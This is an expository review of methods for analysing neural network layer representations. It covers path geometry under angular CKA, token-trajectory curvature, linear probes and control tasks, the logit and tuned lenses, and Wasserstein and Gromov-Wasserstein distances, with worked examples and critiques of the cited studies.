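*Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth condition, called rectifiability, to the three axioms for a distance. It requires the distance between two points to equal the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the sum of its small steps.

Their earlier example, the function that returns 1 for any two different layers, fails this test because dividing a path into 1,000 steps gives it a length of 1,000. Straight-line distance between points on the sphere also fails, though less obviously. Two points 90 degrees apart are 1.41 apart through the interior, but small steps along the surface add up to 1.57. No rescaled table lies inside the sphere, so an analyst who used the straight line as the standard would find every network inefficient, including one that followed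 the shortest available path.

Angular CKA passes in principle. In practice, estimates from a limited number of inputs are biased, and the usual correction cannot be written as an inner product, so it gives no geodesics or angles. Lange and colleagues derived an estimator that can be written this way. It leaves out the diagonals of the centred tables, and its bias shrinks as the inverse square of the number of inputs.

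### The indirect routes of image classifiers

Lange and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, along with VGG networks, an older design without residual connections. They trained each network five times from different random seeds. They found each network's layer path by running 1,000 test images through it, counting each residual block as one step. The correct labels also have a similarity table, in which two images are alike if they belong to the same class, so the labels are a point on the same sphere as the layers and a natural endpoint for the path.

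They expected deeper networks to take smaller steps, because more layers can share the work. They also expected training to straighten the path, because gradient descent should push every layer towards the labels.

The steps were shorter in deeper networks, although even the deepest had a few steps as long as those of shallow ones. Training made most steps longer. Weight growth cannot directly explain this, because angular CKA ignores the overall scale of the representations.

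Interior angles clustered just above 90 degrees, so the typical path made nearly a right-angled turn at every block, contrary to the expectation about straightness. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the right angles alone may mean little. But training sharpened the turns, mostly in shallow, wide networks. The turns also conflict with a theory that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which successive residual blocks are small gradient steps on a single objective and should all move in roughly the same direction.

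To measure how direct the paths were, Lange and colleagues split each step into progress along the geodesic to the labels and deviation at right angles to it. For example, a step that moves 0.1 radians towards the labels and 0.3 radians sideways points about 72 degrees away from the labels. Adding depth shrank both parts of the average step, while adding width reduced deviation. Most of the turn towards the labels came in the last few layers.

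The paths reflected the task to some extent. In a two-dimensional plot, all the networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed nearly the same path. Networks trained on TinyImageNet, a different collection of photographs, started on that path when given the same CIFAR-10 images, then diverged from it. The shared start is weak evidence of shared processing, since early layers still resemble the raw images, but the divergence does depend on what the networks learned.

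Lange and colleagues offer three explanations for the detours. Networks may follow short paths under some other distance. They may be inefficient, which researchers could investigate by penalising long paths during training and measuring the effect on accuracy. Or the architecture may not allow the direct route. Lange and colleagues argue that this last explanation must be at least partly true, because the space of possible layers generally has more dimensions than a block has parameters. With 1,000 images the sphere has 499,499 dimensions, and a block can move the representation in only some of them. The straighter routes of wide networks fit this explanation, but it remains unclear why turns sharpen during training.

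They also repeated the measurements with an angular form of Procrustes distance, and the main trends held. The detours are therefore less likely to be an artifact of CKA, though both distances ignore rotation and uniform scaling and give more weight to high-variance directions.

### Length and curvature of a token's path

For a token path the definitions are simpler, because the points are activations in ordinary space. With h(ℓ) for the activation after layer ℓ,

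v(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)

length = Σ ‖v(ℓ)‖

turning angle at layer ℓ = arccos( v(ℓ) · v(ℓ+1) / (‖v(ℓ)‖ ‖v(ℓ+1)‖) )

The step v(ℓ) is the displacement that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. Researchers usually define the path's curvature as the average turning angle between consecutive steps. This angle is 0 when the path continues straight, and it equals 180 degrees minus the interior angle. Another common measure is the path's length divided by the straight-line distance, or chord, from its start to its end.

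The details of the curvature calculation vary between papers, so the values are seldom comparable. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses one minus the cosine of the turning angle, averages the activations of all the tokens in a word, and leaves out the input embedding. Other papers include the embedding.

### A drift with noise

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, asked whether one simple equation could describe thousands of token paths. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. For each chunk they recorded the path of the last token, from which the model predicts the next one, and found that the paths formed a tight bundle.

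Their equation predicts an activation at layer t + τ from the activation at layer t:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w.

The factors apply from right to left. R(t)ᵀ expresses the activation in terms of the cloud's main directions at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the cloud's spread at the later layer to its spread at the earlier one. R(t + τ) rotates the result to align with the later cloud's main directions. The remainder w is the linear rule's error. The network is deterministic, but Sarfati and colleagues found that they could treat w as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, a mean of zero, and a variance that grew by about 20% with each layer.

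They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the predicted positions from the true ones. Its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the rule takes the main directions and spreads from the later cloud, so the predicted cloud has the right overall shape by construction.

The variance of the noise also depended only on the layer being predicted, not on how many layers the prediction skipped. If individual paths were diffusing like particles in a liquid, errors would build up, and a prediction across ten layers would be much worse than a prediction across one. The linear part seems to describe the bundle, while the noise seems to contain much of what distinguishes one text from another. Sarfati and colleagues similarly suggest that the meaning of a text lies in its deviation from the common route. If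 so, the equation describes the part of the movement that matters least to any particular prediction.

In another test, they kept only the largest 256 of the cloud's 1,024 main directions after every layer and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. The KL divergence between them was about 10% of that between the predictions for two unrelated texts. The main directions slowly rotate with depth and eventually involve the whole space, so the small divergence does not mean that the other 768 dimensions are useless.

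The equation also worked for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models, where errors were much larger than expected.

In controls run by Sarfati and colleagues, random sequences of tokens followed a bundle close to the one for real text, though a linear classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. Much of the common route therefore has little to do with the content of the text. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths moved away from their starting points in straight, nearly parallel lines, and the noise no longer fitted the formula. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at layer 12 and jittered around that point.

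### Curvature and the difficulty of a prompt

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) make the bolder claim that curvature tracks how much computation a prompt requires. They wrote 150 short prompts in five families and ran them through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Multi-step reasoning prompts had average turning angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41° to 48°). Small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat", had angles of 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15° to 18°), and analogies fell in between. The sharpest turns came about 20% to 45% of the way through each model.

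As one of two controls involving layers, Pandey and colleagues passed the prompts through untrained networks, which reduced the differences in curvature between families to less than 0.05 radians. This is good evidence that the differences depend on the trained weights and not just the architecture.

The other control, shuffling the order of the layers, is much weaker because it destroys any steady trend, whatever caused it. In the reported results, related prompts, such as the names of animals, drew closer together relative to other prompts as depth increased, and this trend vanished after shuffling. Shuffling also makes almost any gradual path longer and more jagged, because it separates neighbouring points. A path made of random steps, without any learning, would change in the same way.

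Another reason for caution is that Pandey and colleagues traced most of these paths using the average activation of all the tokens in a prompt, rather than the activation of a single token. Averaging keeps the movement that tokens share and cancels some of what is specific to each, which may be why the angles are so far below 90 degrees. A token whose activation is much longer than the rest can also dominate the average.

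The prompt families also differ in ways other than difficulty. A better test would compare easy and hard problems of the same length and with similar wording, or check whether curvature predicts the model's mistakes. Pandey and colleagues say their findings are observational and do not show that curvature affects behaviour.

They also report that the distance between the two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" grows by a factor of about five from the first layer to the last. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the plot's caption gives a factor of 6.5 "in mock data".

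### What the residual stream produces by itself

A residual layer adds its output to its input, so neighbouring layers have similar representations unless the output is large. The path therefore looks smooth even before training. A useful case to calculate is one in which each layer adds a vector of the same length in an independent random direction.

In a space with many dimensions, nearly every turn in such a path is close to 90 degrees. After L steps the length is L but the chord is only about √L, so a 12-layer path is about 3.5 times as long as its chord. The cosine between the activations after ℓ and ℓ + 1 steps is √(ℓ / (ℓ + 1)), which rises from 0.71 after the first step to 0.96 after the eleventh. So a path can be long and winding, and seem to settle down with depth, without any learning.

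Pandey and colleagues use this cosine to divide the forward pass into three phases. In GPT-2, it is 0.35 to 0.55 in the early layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle and 0.60 to 0.70 near the end. The late drop is more interesting than the rise, because random steps would also produce a rise but not the drop. In the untrained networks, the cosine stayed above 0.92 throughout.

Random steps and untrained networks are different baselines. Random steps turn by 90 degrees, while the paths through Sarfati and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 were nearly straight, perhaps because its layers all added similar vectors. A finding that differs from only one of these baselines may still have an uninteresting explanation.

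Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, tracked a 69-word paragraph through BERT and found the sharpest bending at the word "to". They also report that, compared with chance, token paths have more very flat and very sharp turns and are longer relative to the straight-line distance between their endpoints. From this they argue that attention curves the space through which tokens move, as mass curves spacetime in general relativity.

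The measurements support a much weaker conclusion, that successive layers add vectors whose directions are not random relative to each other. A path can bend even in flat space, and Di Sipio and colleagues acknowledge that the turning angle is only an indirect sign of curvature in the space itself. The comparison with spacetime is a metaphor until someone measures that curvature.

### Growing vectors and the choice of ruler

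Activations usually get longer with depth, which complicates every measure based on straight-line distance. In GPT-2 medium, Sarfati and colleagues found that the cloud of activations stretched further after each layer. The variance of their noise grew about 63-fold between the first layer and the last, but part of that growth occurred because the cloud expanded. To find out whether late layers are harder to predict, one would need to divide the error by the size of the cloud.

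Most transformers rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so a change in direction usually matters more than a change in length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by less than 6 degrees, even though it adds the same amount to the length of the path in both cases.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that the first few layers and the final ones add much more to the residual stream than the layers in between, so the path's total length may depend mainly on those layers. It also reports that additions are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it later. An addition along the stream mostly makes the activation longer, which adds to the path's length but barely affects what the next layer receives.

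Turning angles ignore the length of the steps, so a bend of a given angle counts the same whether the steps on either side are tiny or huge.

Curvature also depends on how the analyst measures angles. *Curved Inference* (2025) measures each step by the change it would cause in the token scores if the unembedding matrix were applied directly. For example, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. If the vocabulary has two tokens, with scores x + y and 0.1y, these steps change the scores by (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the turn between them is less than 6 degrees. Both values are valid, but the second may be more relevant near the end of the network. In the middle, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the step.

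### Short distances and hard computations

Contrary to the straight-path hypothesis, Lange and colleagues showed that trained networks deviate from the geodesics of two particular distances. This does not show that the networks waste effort, because a short distance often does not mean an easy computation.

If a layer keeps both coordinates of the square and adds a third equal to one tenth of their product, the angular CKA distance between its input and output is only 0.4 degrees. Yet a linear classifier can now tell whether the original two coordinates have the same sign, which no linear classifier could do on the square itself. Deleting the second coordinate instead gives a distance of 45 degrees, more than 100 times as large, although a single linear map can do it.

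If the network's task is to determine whether the signs match, a layer that computes the product has done the difficult part, even if it moves the representation only a short distance. A later layer can then enlarge the product and remove everything else, which covers nearly all the distance but takes very little computation.

Lange and colleagues had hoped to measure how complex a function must be to turn one layer into another, but they conclude that such a measure would probably not be a distance in the standard sense. Distances are symmetric, while a transformation can be much easier to perform than to undo. For example, the square and its copy without the second coordinate are 45 degrees apart whichever one we start from, but no function of the copy can restore the original.

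## Reading each layer with probes

Angular CKA is barely affected when a layer computes whether the square's two coordinates have the same sign, because the measure gives that property no special weight. To follow one property through a network, an analyst has to specify it and test for it at every layer. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a layer's activations.

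Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the procedure:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled inputs through it and record the activations h at each layer.
3. For each layer separately, fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), by choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).
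4. Measure accuracy on inputs that the probe was not fitted to, and plot it against depth.

The probes send no training signal back into the network, so they don't change what they measure. Alain and Bengio compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the same object.

### Refitted and frozen probes

If each corner of the rotating square is labeled by the sign of its first coordinate before the rotation, a probe that reads that coordinate gets all four corners right.

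The rotation moves that information into the second coordinate. A probe refitted to the rotated layer uses that coordinate and still scores 100%. If the original probe is applied to the rotated layer without refitting, it classifies B and D correctly but A and C incorrectly, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

A refitted probe tests whether any linear classifier could recover the label from a layer, while a frozen probe tests whether the label is still encoded as it was in an earlier layer. Most published curves come from refitted probes, but the network's later layers have fixed weights, so, like a frozen probe, they can't adjust when the encoding changes. A refitted probe can score 100% on a layer even if the next layer uses a different direction from the probe's.

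### How later layers can seem to gain information

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the 1,000 classes it was trained to recognise. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the sixteenth.

The data processing inequality seems to forbid this. If Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then

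I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A layer works only from what earlier layers pass on, so the last block cannot contain more information about the class than the photograph does.

A probe measures how much information a linear classifier can extract from a layer, which differs from how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

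Part of the fall in error occurs because later probes receive more numbers, which usually makes a probe better. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of ResNet-50 over the whole image, so the input probe received three numbers (the average red, green and blue) and the last probe received 2,048. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) deals with the same problem by reducing language-model activations of up to 4,096 numbers to 300 before comparing them with simple word vectors of that size. In ResNet-50, though, the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of channels cannot explain the whole trend.

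In a transformer, the inequality applies to a whole layer, but most probes read a single token. Attention can bring in information from other positions, so one token's activation can gain information in the strict sense. *World Properties without World Models* probed the last token of names of places and people, and in one model 97% of the names spanned more than one token. At layer 0, the probe received only the final fragment of each of those names.

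### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to a reader with limited computational power. Its example is an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds that decrypting a text increases its usable information, although it adds no information in the classical sense.

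Let V be the class of readers allowed, such as all linear classifiers. In the notation of Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the usable information that a layer Z holds about a label Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach without the activation as input, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. If V contains every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the activation can increase the difference.

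In the square example, suppose the label is whether the two coordinates have the same sign, which is true of A and C. Without the activation, the best prediction is 50:50, which has a cross-entropy of one bit. The linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy also predicts 50:50 at every corner, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding the third coordinate from the previous section, a tenth of the product of the first two, raises the usable information to one bit, because a linear classifier can get arbitrarily close to certainty by putting a large weight on that coordinate.

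That was a tiny change by angular CKA. Deleting the second coordinate is a large one, yet the layer still carries a full bit of information about the sign of the first. A probe can distinguish a change that matters to a given question from one that doesn't, which an unlabelled distance cannot do. But the analyst must think of the question first. A probe for the first coordinate would never reveal that the layer had started computing products.

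The usable information that Z gives about Y can differ from what Y gives about Z, whereas a distance is the same in both directions.

### The order of linguistic properties in BERT

The best-known probe result about language models comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). The paper reported that linguistic properties become readable across BERT's layers in the order in which older language software computed them: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

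Their probes read all the layers up to a given depth instead of one layer at a time. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" of a task is

Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

This average is sensitive to small gains late in the network. A task that gains 20 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards has an expected layer of 1. One extra point at layer 20 nearly doubles it, to 1.9.

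Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reexamined the published results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* The expected layers had a correlation of 0.93 with the traditional order. But for all eight tasks the largest single gain came in the first four layers, and for six of them in the very first. A second measure from the original paper, based on how much weight the probe gave each layer, had a correlation of only 0.32 with that order. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best, and think the data fit equally well with all the properties being spread through the layers in parallel.

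Probing results also depend on the examples used. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) sorted examples by context length, the number of tokens a probe's question spans. Within every range of lengths, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. When the dependency examples were all long and the entity examples all short, the order reversed. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

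Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and most of those orders were impossible under any mix. Some of the ordering is therefore probably real, though the neat sequence of stages is much less certain.

### Probe curves in newer models

The pattern is less clear in models released after BERT (2018). Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for each word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked").

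Linear probes recovered inflection with an accuracy of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Their accuracy on the lemma started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy declined less for probes with a hidden layer. Deep layers therefore seem to keep a good deal of information about the lemma, but linear probes can use less of it than probes with a hidden layer can.

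The steady rise that Alain and Bengio saw doesn't occur in every network either. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. On 24 text-classification tasks, probes of the language models worked best 50% to 70% of the way through the network.

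Odonnat and colleagues probed a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning it on the task that the probes tested. When the task's data differed a lot from the pretraining data, probe accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before fine-tuning but rose through the last layer afterwards. This suggests that ResNet-50's curve may have kept rising simply because the probes predicted the same labels that the network had learned to produce.

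The best results came from choosing the depth and the point of measurement within the layer together. Moving the probe from the end of the residual stream to 60% depth changed a language model's average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Probing the normalised activation that enters the MLP at that depth improved it by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Normalisation cannot add information, but it probably helped because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text, and normalising first stops a few very long vectors from dominating the average.

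### How much the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe with plenty of training data may learn the task on its own, using the activations only to identify the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by training a second probe to predict random part-of-speech tags. Each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

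The activations came from ELMo, a language model older than BERT.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on the real task, and it can memorise almost any labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo encodes.

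Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps probes predict both kinds of tag.

This explanation exposes a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, and argues that a layer can contain the information the control task needs even though the tags are random. A layer that identifies words clearly will make random tags easy for any probe to learn. Selectivity is therefore a good way to compare probes on one layer, but it is less reliable for ranking layers.

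Newer work designs controls to test for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by a margin that position cannot explain. The margin averaged about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

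### Predicting the next token from intermediate layers

A probe can also look for the model's own answer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the activation at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last:

p(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ))).

It is a frozen reader, since U is the model's own unembedding matrix. The tuned lens, from 2023, first applies a correction fitted to each layer:

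p(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm((I + A(ℓ)) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

Training fits A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) by minimising the KL divergence between these probabilities and the model's final ones. The tuned lens becomes the logit lens when both are zero.

Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. At layer 1, the tuned lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at between a fifth and a third of positions, while the logit lens's matched at about 1%. As with the square's gap between 100% and 50%, the information is available but in the wrong format for the final readout.

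Some of those early matches probably involve little computation. Knowing which tokens tend to follow which is enough to make "Francisco" a reasonable guess after "San". A table of common token pairs would be a useful baseline for the first few layers.

Lombardo and colleagues then used the lenses to look for stages in the computation. For each layer they took the directions along which A(ℓ) makes its strongest corrections and called their span the predictive readout subspace. They compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers by the average cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In all eight models this similarity rose, levelled off and fell.

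| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Similarity of neighbouring subspaces | rising | nearly level | falling |
| Logit lens matches final prediction | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

They interpret the first phase as producing several candidate tokens, the middle phase as strengthening one of them, and the last phase as putting that token into the format that the unembedding matrix reads. During the middle phase, the tuned lens's match rate rises to about 56%. In the last phase, the layers' additions to the residual stream become up to ten times larger. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the first and last phases grew little.

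The general progression is believable, since it appears in two model families and the two lenses together show a late change of format. The boundaries between phases are less convincing, because the method splits the similarity curve in half and places one breakpoint in each half, so it would find three phases in any curve that rises and falls smoothly. The tuned lens's accuracy also improves gradually across all three phases.

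The subspace itself may also be less reliable in late layers. A(ℓ) describes how far a layer's format is from the final one, so there is less to correct near the end, and the strongest directions of a small correction may be partly noise from training the lens. That noise would lower the similarity between neighbouring layers even if the model were doing nothing new. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on the models.

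### Removing a property

To find out whether a network uses what a probe can read, one can remove it and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues gave this approach the name amnesic probing in 2021. In its simplest form, the analyst takes the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

After the square's rotation, the refitted probe reads the second coordinate, so w is (0, 1) and removal sets that coordinate to zero. A network whose final step uses the second coordinate can then no longer distinguish the corners, while the answers of one that uses only the first don't change. The probe scored 100% on both networks, so we could not have used its curve to determine which one we had.

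A layer in a real model may store a property along several directions, so after each removal the analyst should fit a new probe and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. This removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. Li and Subramani's results on lemmas suggest that other information can remain in a form that a later MLP might use. If the output doesn't change, the model may be using information that the removals missed.

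A change in the output can also mislead. Removing a direction always removes other information too, and the edited activation may be unlike any that the later layers received in training. Removing the same number of random directions gives an estimate of this general damage, but it doesn't account for properties that are correlated in the data. If the positive reviews in a dataset also tend to be long, deleting the sentiment direction will delete some of the information about length, and a model that relied only on length will get worse.

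## Wasserstein distance between the activations of two layers

Wasserstein distance compares two layers by the least work needed to move the whole cloud of activations in one layer onto the cloud in the other. Unlike a probe, it does not need a label for every input. It also does not use information about which activation in the first layer became which activation in the second.

### Couplings and costs

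Suppose the first cloud has n points x(i), each with mass 1/n, and the second has m points y(j), each with mass 1/m. A coupling is a table π in which π(i, j) is the amount of mass that goes from x(i) to y(j). No entry is negative, each row adds up to 1/n and each column adds up to 1/m, so all the mass leaves and every destination receives its share. The usual cost of moving one unit of mass is the squared straight-line distance. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the lowest total cost that any coupling can reach:

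W₂² = min over π of Σ π(i, j) ‖x(i) − y(j)‖².

Its square root, W₂, satisfies all three axioms for a distance. Wasserstein-1 distance, or W₁, uses distance rather than squared distance as the cost. When the clouds have the same number of points, at least one optimal coupling is a one-to-one pairing. Otherwise a point may have to split its mass between several destinations.

On a line, pairing the two sets of values in sorted order minimizes the mean squared distance. Suppose a layer sends the values 0, 1 and 5 to 2, 6 and 1. The squared movements are 4, 25 and 16, with a mean of 15. Sorting pairs 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 5 with 6, so W₂² is only 1. Sorting works because, if a < b and c < d, pairing a with d and b with c gives a total squared distance that is 2(b − a)(d − c) larger than pairing a with c and b with d. Swapping the partners of any two values paired out of order therefore reduces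 the total.

Gaussian clouds also have an exact formula, which Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, gives for clouds centred at zero. With the means m₀ and m₁ included, it is

W₂² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + Tr( Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ ),

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices and Tr adds up the diagonal. In one dimension this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is √(9 + 1), or 3.16, from one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

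For clouds of any shape, W₂² equals the squared distance between their means plus the W₂² between the clouds after centring. An analyst can therefore check how much of a reported distance comes from the difference between the means.

### What the distance leaves out

Rotating the square by 90 degrees gives a mean squared displacement of 4 but a W₂ of 0, because the corners land on the same four positions. A rotation of only 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond and gives a W₂ of 1.08. Turning the points half as far produces the larger distance. (The Gaussian formula gives 0 in both cases, because neither rotation changes the mean or the covariance.)

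Peyré points out that infinitely many patterns of individual movement produce the same evolution of a cloud of points. For example, the points in a round Gaussian cloud can rotate about its center by any amount without changing the cloud. We therefore cannot determine from the clouds of activations at successive layers which pattern the network followed.

This can hide real computation. Suppose a layer swaps corners A and B and leaves C and D in place. W₂ is again 0, but the new first coordinate is minus the product of the two old coordinates. The layer therefore computes whether the old coordinates have the same sign, which no linear classifier could read from the original square.

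Within one network, we know where each token's activation moves between layers, so we need a reason to use Wasserstein distance, which ignores that pairing. One good reason is to test whether the network moves the activations efficiently by comparing its movement with the optimal transport plan, as the next section discusses. Another is that the points may have no natural pairing. Fraiman (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations*, represents each text as a distribution of its token vectors so that texts of different lengths can be compared. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) computes W₁ between short spans of last-layer activations from different attempts at a problem. It uses W₁ rather than comparing averages because the spans' distributions differ in shape as well as in mean.

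### KL divergence, CKA and Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The table applies W₂ and three of its neighbours to changes in the square.

| Change to the square | W₂ | KL divergence | Linear CKA | Gromov-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by (3, 4) | 5 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Double every coordinate | 1.41 | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| Rotate by 45° | 1.08 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Rotate by 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
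| Swap A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and doesn't depend on how far apart different outcomes are. If we shift the square by a hundredth of a unit or by a million units, the two clouds share no points and the divergence is infinite, whereas W₂ grows with the shift. Analysts can avoid the infinite divergence by blurring the clouds or fitting Gaussians to them, but the result then depends on the blur or the fit.

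CKA matches activations by input, so it detects the swap. It does not detect the shift or the doubling, but W₂ detects both. If W₂ is large and CKA is close to 1, an analyst should therefore first suspect that the whole cloud has moved or grown.

Gromov-Wasserstein distance drops the assumption that the two layers share a space. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, start from the distances between inputs within each layer, D₁ and D₂, and look for the coupling that preserves them best:

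GW² = min over π of Σ (D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l))² π(i, j) π(k, l).

The sum runs over pairs of points in the first layer, i and k, and pairs in the second, j and l. It uses only distances within each layer, so the layers can have different numbers of units, such as 768 and 4,096. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either layer's points doesn't change the sum.

Gao and colleagues object to plain Wasserstein distance between layers because it assumes that the layers share a common space, which they think is very unlikely even for layers of equal width. Their objection is fair for a network without a residual stream, or for the vectors inside an attention head. It is weaker for the residual stream, where subtracting one layer's activation from another's has a definite meaning.

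Gao and colleagues' method does not track which input produced each point, so swapping inputs does not change the result. They count this as an advantage, but it is also a drawback. If we used the known pairing instead of searching for the best one, the formula would compare two tables of distances directly, much as RSA does. They found blocks of similar layers in algebraic, language and vision models. For BERT on Yelp reviews, the change began at block 9, and a plain histogram of the distances between inputs also showed it there. Searching for a pairing is worthwhile mainly when none is known, since CKA can already compare layers of different widths.

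### Estimating the distance from samples

A layer cloud is a sample of the activations that the layer could produce, and samples in many dimensions are sparse. According to Quemy, the error of a sampled Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many points, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 65,536 times as many in 16. In 768 dimensions, halving the error is infeasible unless the cloud occupies far fewer dimensions.

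Suppose two separate samples of 4,000 points are drawn from the same 768-dimensional Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 along every coordinate. The true Wasserstein distance is 0 because the distributions are identical. But two random points are typically about 39 apart, and even the nearest of the 4,000 candidates is typically about 36 away, so the distance estimated from the samples is at least about 36. An analyst who thought the samples came from different layers would report a large movement between them.

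Quemy's answer is to measure this error and subtract it. The procedure for each pair of neighbouring layers is as follows:

1. Project both clouds onto 16 directions chosen by principal component analysis.
2. Draw 4,000 tokens from one layer and a separate 4,000 from the next, and find the cheapest pairing exactly.
3. Draw two separate samples from the *same* layer, find their cheapest pairing, and subtract its cost.
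4. If that same-layer cost exceeds 30% of the cost under study, report no result.

Under the last rule, Quemy could resolve only four of the 12 transitions in Pythia-160m after removing the common shift. Between layers 4 and 7, the same-layer transport cost was about 2.5 to 2.9 times the squared movement that remained after subtracting it. Without that subtraction, a plot of those layers would have shown mostly sampling error.

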